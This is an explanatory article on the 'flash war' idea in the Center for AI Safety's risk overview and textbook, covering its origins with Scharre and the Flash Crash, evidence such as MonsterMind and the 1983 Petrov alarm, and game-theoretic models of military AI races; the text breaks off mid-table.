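# Flash war in the Center for AI Safety's risk overview and textbook

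## What a flash war is and how the idea reached the Center for AI Safety

A flash war is a conflict that automated military systems start or escalate faster than people can intervene. The name is modelled on the Flash Crash, the sudden fall and recovery of US stock prices on 6 May 2010, to which automated trading contributed. Writers on military technology were using the term by 2015. It later appeared in two texts from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks that moves "too quickly for humans to step in". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, returned to the idea in a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024).

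Suppose that two rival states each use automated retaliation, meaning that their defence systems have standing permission to strike back at any attack they detect. A sensor fault makes the first system register a missile launch that never happened, and it fires. The second system detects this real attack and fires back. The first system then detects the return fire, which seems to confirm the original false reading. After the initial fault, both systems are working as their designers intended. An officer who looks at the screen a few minutes later is too late to catch the false alarm, because a real war is already under way.

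A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve the system's actions, could stop this chain of events at any step, given enough time and enough doubt about the machine's reports. The example could involve a missile battery or a program that attacks computer networks instead of a robot that hunts people, as long as the system can act without human approval.

### From trading floors to battlefields

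The term appears in *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), an essay the news site Defense One published while governments were meeting in Geneva to debate lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, target and kill without human intervention. Its simplest example of machines escalating against each other is a price war between two booksellers on Amazon. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the rival's program then set its own at about 1.2706 times the first, so each full round multiplied the price by roughly 1.268. At one round a day, a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million in 52 days. The real book's price rose above $23 million before someone at one of the booksellers noticed.

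The same arithmetic applies in the simplest model of combat. If each side answers an attack with some multiple of the force it received, the exchange dies down when the product of the two multiples is below one, and grows when the product is above one, until one side runs out of weapons. A little restraint on one side does not stop the spiral, just as the booksellers' prices kept rising even though one of them always undercut the other.

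A Defense One essay applied the pattern to computer networks in a hypothetical scenario. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's systems automatically, a practice known as hacking back, and A's defences attack in return. As the volume of attacks rises past preset thresholds, the retaliation spreads to new networks. People who notice in time still face a bad choice, because whichever country stops first leaves itself exposed. Hacking back was not US policy, according to the essay.

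Paul Scharre gave the idea its fullest early treatment. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who, according to TIME, led the Pentagon working group that drafted the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. He then joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His 2016 CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, starts from the work of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial disasters. Perrow argued that some systems are both complex and tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can react. Accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable over a long enough time.

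Scharre's military example was the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first case, the Patriot's software mistook a British Tornado for a missile, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and the operator gave the approval the battery needed to fire. A human in the loop is therefore a weaker safeguard when that person has learned to trust the machine. Armed forces also face an enemy, which nuclear plants and airlines mostly do not. Scharre listed a faster pace of interaction and unforeseen interactions between opposing systems among the hazards that competition adds.

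Those two hazards are the core of the argument in Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Part IV of the book, titled "Flash War", has three chapters. The first begins with stock trading, where competitors had already handed decisions to machines for speed. Scharre distinguishes two ways this went wrong. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released a faulty program that it couldn't switch off. Within 45 minutes the program had made 4 million trades and lost $460 million, more than the firm's entire assets. Scharre compares this to a runaway gun, since most of the damage stayed inside one company. He compares the Flash Crash to a forest fire, because one badly specified selling program set off everybody else's.

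A flash war would arise from the interaction between opposing sides' automated systems, which makes it hard to test for. Trading firms test their programs on real market data before release, and accidents still happen. Scharre pointed out in a May 2018 Carnegie Council talk on *Army of None* that these firms won't show their algorithms to competitors. Armies have even less reason to share theirs. Each side can therefore test its own system thoroughly and still know very little about how the two will interact.

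*Army of None* draws on real incidents to extend the idea from markets to combat. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan announced that it would shoot down drones entering its territory, and China replied that it would treat this as an act of war and strike back. People made those threats and could have chosen not to carry them out. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of new technologies, described to Scharre what might happen if people did not have that choice. In her scenario, autonomous patrols face each other on the border between India and Pakistan, each with permission to escalate in self-defence and links to other systems.

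Markets use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. US exchanges pause the whole market if the S&P 500 index drops 7 percent below the previous day's close, pause it again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. Since 2012, individual stocks have had breakers too. If a stock's price stays outside a band around its recent average for more than 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. These breakers tripped more than 1,200 times on one day in August 2015. Circuit breakers don't prevent trading programs from making errors, but they keep those errors from triggering more while people work out what happened.

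In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre wrote that regulators manage flash crashes with circuit breakers but "battlefields lack these fail-safes". He made the same point at the Carnegie Council, where he said war has "no referee to call time-out". Nobody can undo a missile strike, either, the way regulators and exchanges cancelled tens of thousands of plainly mistaken trades after the Flash Crash.

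An off-switch on each weapon would not be an adequate substitute for a market's circuit breaker. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, told Scharre that human operators could act as the circuit breaker for a swarm of robots and "just shut it down". Scharre's book gives reasons this might fail. The swarm may be out of contact, the fault may keep it from accepting the command, or a software switch may itself have bugs. Even a perfect switch would halt only one side, whereas a market's circuit breaker works because it binds every trader at once.

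Scharre thought a flash war was more likely in cyberspace than in physical combat, a distinction people tend to leave out when they borrow the phrase. Bradford Tousley, an office director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told him that a hypersonic weapon might cover 700 miles in 20 minutes, which is a very long time for a trading algorithm. Scharre largely agreed. He wrote that a physical war that runs out of control in seconds "seems unlikely", because accidents with missiles and undersea robots would unfold over minutes and hours. He called a "flash cyberwar" "a real possibility", but noted that there was no publicly known case of automated hacking back.

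The physical limit is a good objection to a war fought in milliseconds. It is less reassuring about retaliation on warning, where a system decides to fire when it detects a launch, before anything lands. Missiles may take 20 minutes to arrive, but the orders on both sides could go out in the first few seconds. Scharre also acknowledged that slower accidents can do lasting harm, since a country that has lost people may not believe the attack was a mistake, or may not care.

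### The path into the AI risk literature

Hendrycks described a version of this worry a year before the overview, without calling it a flash war. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide for AI researchers on how to think about existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. An appendix covers eight speculative hazards, starting with weaponization. The dangers listed under that heading include an "automated retaliation system accident", which "could rapidly escalate and give rise to a major war". The sentence has no citation, although several of the examples just before it do, including one about giving AI systems control of nuclear silos. It also does not mention stock markets or explain how the escalation would work.

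The same paper contains other parts of the explanation. In a list of safe design principles, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend loose coupling between components because it makes a rapid cascade of failures less likely and leaves time to adjust. They cite Perrow, the sociologist on whom Scharre had relied. Two hostile systems with orders to retaliate against each other are about as tightly coupled as systems can be, though the paper does not make that connection. Right after the sentence on retaliation, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the nation with the most intelligent AI might gain a strategic advantage, so nations may find it hard not to build ever more powerful AI weapons.

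The overview brought the accident and the rivalry together. Mazeika was again a co-author, Thomas Woodside was the third, and all three worked at the Center for AI Safety. They wrote it for a wide audience, with stories and illustrations, and note in a footnote that most of their other writing is for empirical AI researchers. The textbook is for students and other newcomers. It came out online in November 2024 and has a CRC Press edition dated 2025.

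Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risks into four categories, each with its own kind of cause:

| Category | Kind of cause | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Someone sets out to do harm, for example by using AI to design a pathogen |
| AI race | Environmental/structural | Competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it |
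| Organizational risks | Accidental | Complex systems and the organisations that run them produce accidents |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | People lose control of an AI that is more intelligent than they are |

"Environmental/structural" means that the cause lies in the situation surrounding the actors, so harm can occur without malicious people or defective machines. A general may think automated retaliation is reckless but install it anyway, because the rival's system will respond in seconds, faster than a committee of officers could. A more cautious general in the same post would face the same competitive pressure, which is the push to adopt a risky technology because rivals may gain by adopting it first. Dangers of this type are usually called structural risks.

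The overview places flash war under the AI race, although an error sets it off and accidents have their own category. The placement makes sense because false alarms occur in any warning system, but one can become a war within minutes only if both sides have removed the people who might have caught it. According to the overview, competition leads them to do so. The categories overlap, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the four sources of risk can set off and reinforce one another. The choice of category still affects the remedy. Better sensors would be most of the answer if the cause were simply bad engineering, but rivalry can put each side under pressure to remove the human check even when its sensors are excellent.

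The overview cites Scharre's *Army of None* for its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, not for the idea of a flash war. It defines them as weapons that can "identify, target, and kill without human intervention". Scharre's own definition, quoted in Klare's (2018) review of the book, is a little broader. It covers any weapon that can search for targets, decide to engage them and engage them on its own, so it also includes a drone that hunts radars.

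The paragraph that introduces flash war comes two subsections later. Its only citation supports the account of the Flash Crash and is to a paper on high-frequency trading in the crash, by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues in *The Journal of Finance*. The paragraph cites no source for the term "flash war" or for the comparison between markets and war, and it does not mention circuit breakers.

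## The 2023 overview: from faster combat to a war nobody chose

Flash war comes at the end of a five-step argument in the overview's subsection on automated warfare. Hendrycks and colleagues start with AI that helps commanders understand the battlefield and finish with a war that nobody decided to fight. Some of the steps are better supported than others.

| Step | Support in the overview |
|---|---|
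| AI speeds up combat | Reasoning about sensors and data; a 2020 simulation in which an AI beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 |
| People can no longer keep pace | A prediction, without a source |
| Militaries delegate more decisions to AI | An autonomous drone attack in Libya (2020) and an AI-guided drone swarm in Israeli operations (2021) |
| Several rival states automate retaliation | One reported US program, MonsterMind; otherwise assumed |
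| One false alarm starts a spiral | A Soviet false alarm in 1983 and the Flash Crash |

Software can sort through more sensor data than a staff can read, so an army that uses it can act sooner. Its opponent then needs software to respond in time, which speeds up combat again. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to continue until people can't follow the battlefield and must hand over decisions to machines. The dogfight is limited evidence for that, because a general staff deciding whether to answer an attack has more time than a fighter pilot. Both drone cases come from fighting that people had already started, so they show machines picking targets but not deciding to attack another state.

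The evidence on speed is better for computer networks. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a 2016 DARPA contest for automated hacking programs. The programs had to find and patch flaws within seconds instead of the usual months, while looking for weaknesses in their opponents' systems. Vignard adds that ordinary network defences already respond too fast for anyone to watch in real time.

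Hendrycks and colleagues present the last two steps as hypothetical, describing what could happen if several nations automated their defences. They expect rivalry to push states in this direction, but they don't estimate how many would allow retaliation without human approval. The same subsection covers two other dangers, in which people still choose to fight. Commanders could blame war crimes on faulty machines, and leaders who misjudge how new weapons have changed the balance of power could start a war they wrongly expect to win.

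### The "Automated Warfare" story

The overview uses a short fictional story to show how such a war could start. Militaries first ask AI systems for advice, and the systems make reliably better decisions than people. Then a new technology makes attacks faster and harder to detect. Officers fear that they could lose a war before they could respond, so they reluctantly give AI more control over retaliation. They know a malfunction could cause a war and would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their rivals to hold back. One day a system wrongly detects an attack and strikes. The other side's systems strike back, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began.

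The story also describes a gradual loss of control, in which no general decides to remove the human in the loop. For years, officials stress that people must make the major decisions, but each handover to AI leaves those people less to do. A ban on only the final handover might come too late, because the military could by then have lost the staff and procedures that human decisions require.

The overview also adds the problem of opacity. The people responding to the crisis struggle to find its source because they can't see why the AI systems acted. This is a separate problem from speed. Even if both sides stopped shooting for ten minutes, officers who couldn't tell whether the first attack was real still wouldn't know how to respond.

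Hendrycks and colleagues also make some convenient assumptions in their scenario. The faulty system can attack based on its own reading, apparently without a second sensor to contradict it. The other side then retaliates hard enough to keep the exchange going, although a weaker response might have let it die down.

### MonsterMind

The overview's evidence that a government would let computers retaliate is a program called MonsterMind. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) "has" this program. They say it detects and blocks cyberattacks by itself and would launch a counter-attack with no human involvement. They cite an article in Wired magazine, which had interviewed Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's secret documents in 2013.

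Other press reports of the Wired interview describe MonsterMind as unfinished. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* quotes Wired's description of it as "in the works", and SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* says the agency was still developing it. Both describe software that would scan internet traffic for early signs of a foreign attack and respond automatically. James Bamford, who interviewed Snowden for Wired, was more tentative about retaliation in a later article, quoted by Vignard, where he wrote of "indications it could also include an automated strike-back capability". The NSA declined to comment. The public evidence therefore suggests that the NSA was developing a program that may have included automatic retaliation, but doesn't show that the agency ever put such retaliation into use.

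Snowden himself warned that an automatic counter-attack could hit an innocent party, because attackers often route their attacks through other countries. He imagined someone in China disguising an attack as Russian, so that "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital," as The Christian Science Monitor quotes him. He also feared that an algorithm's mistake could lead to missiles and bombs.

Snowden's hospital example requires only one automated side and someone to deceive it. In a flash war, Russian systems would also have to strike back automatically, and the reports on MonsterMind contain no evidence about whether they do. The overview's chain of events always begins with an accident, so it leaves out deliberate deception like that in Snowden's example. Vignard writes that an attacker could set off a "flash conflict" on purpose with a cyber operation designed for it. Hendrycks and colleagues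 mention mistaken retaliation against third parties in their pages on cyberwarfare, but they don't connect it to flash war.

US rules at the time would not have settled the matter, because the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which Scharre's working group drafted, did not apply to cyber systems. According to Vignard, people familiar with the drafting said these were left out because including them would have delayed an urgent policy. The US government has since become more open about wanting automation in cyber operations. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, which Kraprayoon and Ee discuss in *When AI runs the operations*, it promises to adopt AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption". The pledge covers offence as well as defence, but it does not commit the government to retaliating without human approval.

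### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the Serpukhov-15 command center near Moscow, judged the alarm to be false. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, quotes the usual explanation that a rare alignment of sunlight on high clouds with the launch-detection satellites caused the alarm.

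Hendrycks and colleagues write that Soviet protocol was to treat such a warning as a real attack and respond with nuclear weapons. They say a counterstrike would have been "the likely outcome" if Petrov had passed the warning on to his superiors. They cite no source for the episode, but their version is common. The website Russia Matters, for example, calls a counter-strike Moscow's "natural response".

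Pavel Podvig, a UNIDIR researcher who studies Russian nuclear forces, disputes this. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch. He also could not have kept the warning from his superiors, because the system automatically sent its alerts up the chain of command to the air defence forces, the general staff and then the national leadership. Petrov called his commanders and told them the alarm was false, whereas the overview says he ignored it.

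Podvig says that even if those commanders had believed the computer, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. The leadership would have decided to fire only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Podvig has much better evidence for his view than the overview offers for its own. He has worked on the incident since at least 2000, when *False alarm, nuclear danger*, which he wrote with Forden and Postol, described the political tension around it. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks before the alarm, killing 269 people. Frightened leaders might have departed from procedure, so there was some danger that night, but that possibility doesn't show that nuclear war was probable.

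Hendrycks and colleagues present the Petrov episode as proof that automated retaliation is dangerous, but the Soviet Union had automated only the warning. An AI with authority over the whole chain of command might well have launched. If an AI had replaced only Petrov, it could have confirmed the false alarm, but people above it would still have had to decide what to do.

The case does show that a computer can give a false alarm a rating of "high reliability". Petrov doubted the warning because his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles, not a handful, and because no radar or telescope had confirmed the launch. A programmer could write both checks into software, but it is harder to foresee every check that a future false alarm will require.

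The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions before retaliating would keep a state from starting a flash war over a false alarm, because a false alarm produces no explosions. It would not stop the state from retaliating if the other side had fired because of its own false alarm, since those explosions would be real.

### What happened in the Flash Crash

The overview says that a feedback loop between trading algorithms turned "ordinary market fluctuations" into a trillion-dollar loss within minutes. The size of the loss is about right. *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that share indices fell 9 percent and more than a trillion dollars was lost within 30 minutes. The overview is less accurate about the cause, despite citing a detailed study of it, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017).

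Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and published their findings on 30 September 2010. The CFTC lists the findings as *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and Kirilenko and colleagues quote them at length. The market was already unusually volatile when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures tied to the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

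That rule contained a feedback loop, because the program sold faster whenever trading picked up, even if falling prices were the cause. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day.

The crash began with a very large order, which led to the year's biggest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position. The program did what its users had told it to do. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce the crash as an example of an escalating error, whereas Vignard points out that flash crashes "are not errors per se", since each algorithm follows its own correct logic. A flash war might also start without a false alarm, because two systems could escalate even if both read the situation correctly.

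Kirilenko and colleagues studied the high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly all day without building up large positions. Using records of every account that traded the E-mini from 3 to 6 May, they found that these traders' pattern did not change when prices collapsed. High-frequency traders and slower market makers both bought on balance as prices fell, but together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sell order for 75,000. An article on the crash from the London School of Economics adds that high-frequency traders tend to sell just before prices fall, which traditional market makers don't do. The regulators based part of their official report on an early version of the study, so the two are not fully independent.

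An automatic rule in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped the fall by pausing E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier price. But some individual shares and funds kept falling after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level.

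The comparison with war holds best for the way systems interact. The high-frequency programs showed the same pattern on 3, 4 and 5 May as on the day of the 2010 crash. This fits Scharre's warning that testing each side's system alone reveals little about how the two will interact. Vignard notes that unexpected interactions could arise even within a single military, between systems from different suppliers. The 2010 crash was followed by a similar "Flash Rally" in US government bonds in October 2014.

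A flash war differs from a flash crash in what can end the spiral. A falling price gives buyers a reason to step in, and a five-second pause was enough to steady the market, but an incoming missile gives the other side no such reason to calm things down. The exchange could also halt everyone at once, which no one can do on Scharre's battlefield. A war set off by a false alarm is easier to stop in one respect, because checking can remove the reason to fight if it happens in time. Checking would not have stopped the mutual fund from selling, because it really did want to sell.

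### What a human check is worth: an illustrative example

Suppose two rival states each have a 1 percent chance per year of a false alarm that triggers retaliation, and that these chances are independent. The probability that neither state retaliates by mistake in ten years is 0.99 to the power of 20 (two states times ten years), or about 82 percent, which leaves about an 18 percent chance of at least one mistaken retaliation. If a human check stopped nine in ten mistaken retaliations, each state's yearly chance would fall to 0.1 percent, and the ten-year chance for the two together would fall to about 2 percent.

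| Illustrative assumptions | Chance of at least one mistaken retaliation in ten years |
|---|---|
| Two states, no human check | 18% |
| Two states, a human check that stops nine in ten | 2% |
| Two states, a human check that stops five in ten | 10% |
| Two states, no human check, one-tenth as many false alarms | 2% |
| Four states, no human check | 33% |

All these inputs are invented, and Hendrycks and colleagues supply no real ones. They give reasons to expect that faster combat would lower the share of false alarms that a person catches, but they don't estimate by how much. If that share fell from nine in ten to five in ten, the risk in the example would rise from 2 to 10 percent.

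The rate of false alarms matters just as much. A machine that raised one-tenth as many would be as safe with no human check as the original system was with a check that caught nine in ten. This possibility deserves more attention than it gets in the overview, where the fictional militaries hand over control because their AI systems outperform people. Podvig told Korducki that Soviet false alarms were relatively common, and none led to a launch, so the layers of checking must have stopped every one. Two such checks would let through only one false alarm in a hundred if they were independent. Officers who all rely on the same faulty satellite would catch fewer, because their checks are not independent.

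The 18 percent is also the chance of a mistaken strike, which may not lead to war. If half of such strikes grew into wars, the ten-year chance of war without a human check would be just under 10 percent. If only one in a hundred did, it would be about 0.2 percent. The share that would grow into wars depends on how the other side responds. It can't be estimated from the overview's precedents, because nobody retaliated in 1983 and the Flash Crash happened in a financial market.

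## The textbook: flash war as a product of competition

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, repeats the overview's pages on the military AI race almost word for word. The first chapter has the same accounts of Petrov and the Flash Crash and the same story about automated militaries, so its precedents have the same weaknesses. A companion page on the textbook's website, *AI Race*, has a quiz question about why automated warfare could make conflict more likely. Part of the model answer is that automatic retaliation could turn accidents into full-blown wars.

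The first chapter leaves out the overview's suggestions for slowing AI races. Its introduction to the subject still says that "policy suggestions" will follow, but the discussion ends with a story about an automated economy, and the chapter moves on to accidents inside organisations. The textbook returns to remedies for military AI about 450 pages later, in a chapter on governance. Chapter 7, which comes between the two, adds game theory models, mostly absent from the overview, to explain why rivals would automate against their own interests.

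### Why each side automates

Chapter 7 is about collective action problems, in which choices that are rational for each party leave all of them worse off. Hendrycks begins with the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two burglary suspects in separate cells. Each serves one year if both stay silent and three years if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so both confess and serve three years instead of one.

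Arms races can work the same way. Each government is safer with more weapons whether or not its rival arms, so both spend heavily and neither gains an advantage. Hendrycks uses the security dilemma to describe how this could happen between countries that aren't planning to attack each other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. One country notices that its neighbour has better weapons and builds up to match, and the neighbour sees the build-up and responds. With military AI, the same pressure leads both to hand more decisions to machines.

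Hendrycks also says that a government might automate retaliation to convince a rival that any attack would bring a swift response. Removing the human is part of the appeal, since a leader might hesitate. Earlier warning of attacks would reduce the need for speed, but it would not remove this motive, which has little to do with keeping up.

The textbook's example of automated retaliation is again MonsterMind, but the two chapters' descriptions of it conflict. Chapter 1 describes a system that the NSA "was developing" and that might retaliate in future, wording that also appears in a version of the overview. In chapter 7, Hendrycks describes a working program that blocked attacks and then launched its own. The press reports support only the description in chapter 1.

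A third model, attrition, resembles an auction in which competitors bid the chance of catastrophe they are willing to tolerate. The highest bidder wins if the catastrophe doesn't happen, but everyone bears the risk. When the catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good, two equally well-informed competitors will accept up to a 33 percent chance of it. Hendrycks applies the model mainly to AI companies but notes that it also fits militaries.

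One way to arrive at that figure is to find the risk at which competing stops being worthwhile. Suppose the prize is worth X, the catastrophe is worth −X, and each competitor has an even chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If the risk of catastrophe is p, each can expect (1 − p)X/2 − pX, which falls to zero when p is one-third. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad as the prize is good, the threshold would be about 5 percent. The 33 percent figure therefore depends on competitors fearing catastrophe no more than they want to win. Hendrycks adds that real competitors may misjudge the danger and accept an even higher risk, and that races may favour those who underestimate it.

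The textbook also covers first-strike advantage, where a state does better by attacking than by waiting. In Hendrycks's payoff table, two states that both wait get 2 points each, and two that both attack get 1 each. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0, so this is another Prisoner's Dilemma. AI could create this advantage by enabling cyberattacks on infrastructure, or by giving a state a sudden lead that it might want to use before its rivals catch up. Hendrycks doesn't connect this to automated retaliation, but a large first-strike advantage makes it riskier to spend time checking a warning before retaliating.

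### When more than two states race

Hendrycks discusses flash war again in a passage on races with several competitors, citing the overview for the idea. The false alarm and the spiral are the same as before, but when several nations use automated systems, one system's mistaken response can draw in every nation it targets. He adds, citing a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, that people could lose control of weapons of mass destruction this way.

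Every system in this scenario has the goal its owners gave it, which is to defend their nation from attack. Much AI safety research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but success at that would not prevent this war. The war could start even if the systems were nearly perfect at detecting attacks, because a single error is enough.

Hendrycks also doubts that a human in the loop would be enough. If AI systems told soldiers to retaliate, safety would depend on "the chance that soldiers would willfully disobey". This is a good objection to relying on a human who only presses the button, and the Patriot operator who approved the strike on a British Tornado shows how little such a person may add. The objection is weaker when the human has to decide whether an attack is real. Petrov, for example, was assessing a warning and had received no launch order.

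The passage treats automation as a form of free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. States that hold back from automating help keep everyone safe but give up a military advantage. In Hendrycks's general model, a party that contributes gets the shared benefit minus what it gives up to contribute, while a free rider gets the whole benefit, so a party is always better off free riding.

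That description fits drivers and the climate well but nuclear powers poorly. One car makes almost no difference to global warming, whereas a state that automates its missiles adds noticeably to the danger of war and would be among the first to suffer from it. Its restraint therefore protects itself as well as others, so free riding may not be its best choice. More competitors do make agreement harder. Two states form only one pair that could start a spiral, but the nine states with nuclear weapons form 36.

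### A 10 percent chance of extinction

Both texts argue that leaders might knowingly accept enormous risks. In their example, military leaders think that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues write that rational leaders may prefer a 10 percent chance of human extinction to near-certain defeat, because people at war often see the fight as a struggle for survival.

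The figures are illustrative, and the meaning of the 10 percent changes. It is first the chance of losing control, which could lead to extinction, and later the chance of extinction itself. Readers can still check the logic using the numbers as given.

Let the harm of defeat be 1 and the harm of extinction be E. Holding back then has an expected harm of 0.99. If automation removed all risk of defeat, automating would have an expected harm of 0.1 × E, so a leader would automate if they considered extinction less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. If only half of the cases of lost control ended in extinction, the threshold would double to 19.8.

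Someone who valued all lives equally would put extinction above either threshold in most wars. Even if defeat killed everyone in a country of 300 million, extinction would kill more than 25 times as many people. A leader who expects to die in a defeat, and cares mainly about that, might see defeat and extinction as almost equally bad. So the argument is plausible for leaders who care mostly about themselves or their own side, but rationality alone doesn't require anyone to take the gamble.

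Beliefs about the risk matter as much as values. A leader who thought the chance of extinction was 1 percent would automate at any ratio below 99. Relatedly, Hendrycks writes that a better understanding of AI risk could show rival governments that cooperation is in their own interest.

The comparison also leaves out what the rival does. A 99 percent chance of defeat makes most sense if the rival has already automated, but then the rival's weapons carry their own risk of extinction, which remains even if the other side holds back. If both sides automate and each runs an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. Their military advantages may cancel out, leaving both sides with nearly twice the risk and no better chance of winning.

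### Prisoner's Dilemma or stag hunt?

Governments in this position might face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they might also face a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag, but only if they can rely on the other to help.

Hendrycks turns the first game into the second by adding a punishment. Suppose a criminal gang punishes anyone who confesses, and the punishment is as bad as three more years in jail. The table shows how bad each outcome is for one suspect, measured in years in jail.

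| Suspect's choice | Prisoner's Dilemma, other stays silent | Prisoner's Dilemma, other confesses | Stag hunt, other stays silent | Stag hunt, other confesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Confess | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the stag hunt, a suspect does best by making the same choice as the other suspect. With these numbers, a suspect should stay silent if there is at least a 50 percent chance that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect does better by confessing even when the other is certain to stay silent.

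The overview's figures of 10 and 99 percent can produce either game. Suppose two states are going to fight, and a state has a 99 percent chance of winning if it alone has automated. If both or neither have automated, the odds are even. Each automated side adds an independent 10 percent risk of extinction. The table shows one state's expected loss, with defeat again counting as 1.

| Extinction compared with defeat | Neither automates | Only this state automates | Only the rival automates | Both automate | Result |
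|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as bad | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.19 | 0.98 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5.2 times as bad | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.41 | 1.39 | Stag hunt |
| 10 times as bad | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.89 | 2.31 | Both do best to hold back |

The game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a stag hunt at a ratio of about 4.9, and above 5.4 neither state gains by automating. The stag hunt range is narrow because the example assumes that war is coming, so an advantage is always worth having. Leaders who only want to be left alone would gain little from an advantage over a restrained rival, so the stag hunt would fit them over a much wider range.

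The leaders in the overview's story would prefer every country to automate less. That preference fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, since players in either game prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The games differ in what the leaders would do if they were sure their rivals would hold back. In the story, they automate because they don't trust each other, which suggests a stag hunt. But they also fear a new weapon that makes surprise attacks faster. Automated retaliation might help against that weapon even if the rival kept people in charge of its own retaliation, so automation would be attractive whatever the rival did. An agreement would then have to limit the fast weapons as well as automated retaliation.

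Reassurance works only if the race is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the others show it too. Hendrycks proposes that states signal restraint, for example through strict regulation at home, so that others feel safe enough to follow. Yet in his model of the race, each nation does better by escalating whatever the others do. If that is true, a state gains by exploiting its rivals' restraint, and only a change in the payoffs will help, such as a penalty for automating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a gang can impose a penalty by punishing suspects who talk, but no authority stands above the great powers to punish them.

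Repeated dealings offer a partial way out, because states can respond later to what a rival does now. Suppose the suspects in the original dilemma keep meeting, and each will confess in every later round if the other confesses once. Staying silent is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three. But a flash war could prevent another round, and a state can't respond to a rival's automation without knowing about it.

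### What could stop the race

The overview recommends that nuclear-armed countries keep making clear, at home and abroad, that a human must always decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. States could follow this rule without giving up AI in other roles. But the rule covers only nuclear weapons, and Scharre thought a flash war was more likely in cyberspace. For cyberattacks, the overview recommends using AI to strengthen defences, which could leave states with fewer successful attacks to retaliate against. It also calls for international agreements with strong verification and enforcement.

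In the textbook's passage on flash war, Hendrycks suggests a sacrifice in which nations would limit their military AI by cutting funding and slowing or halting development. Preventing a flash war requires less than that. A state could keep using AI for surveillance, logistics and shooting down incoming missiles while requiring a person to approve any strike on another country.

The governance chapter sets out three options for military AI in general:

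| Option | Model or precedent | Hendrycks's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation and norms of use | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and norms against using nuclear weapons first | Leading states would still gain from better AI, and it is hard to decide which abilities to prohibit |
| Verification | Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors might need access to any site in a country |
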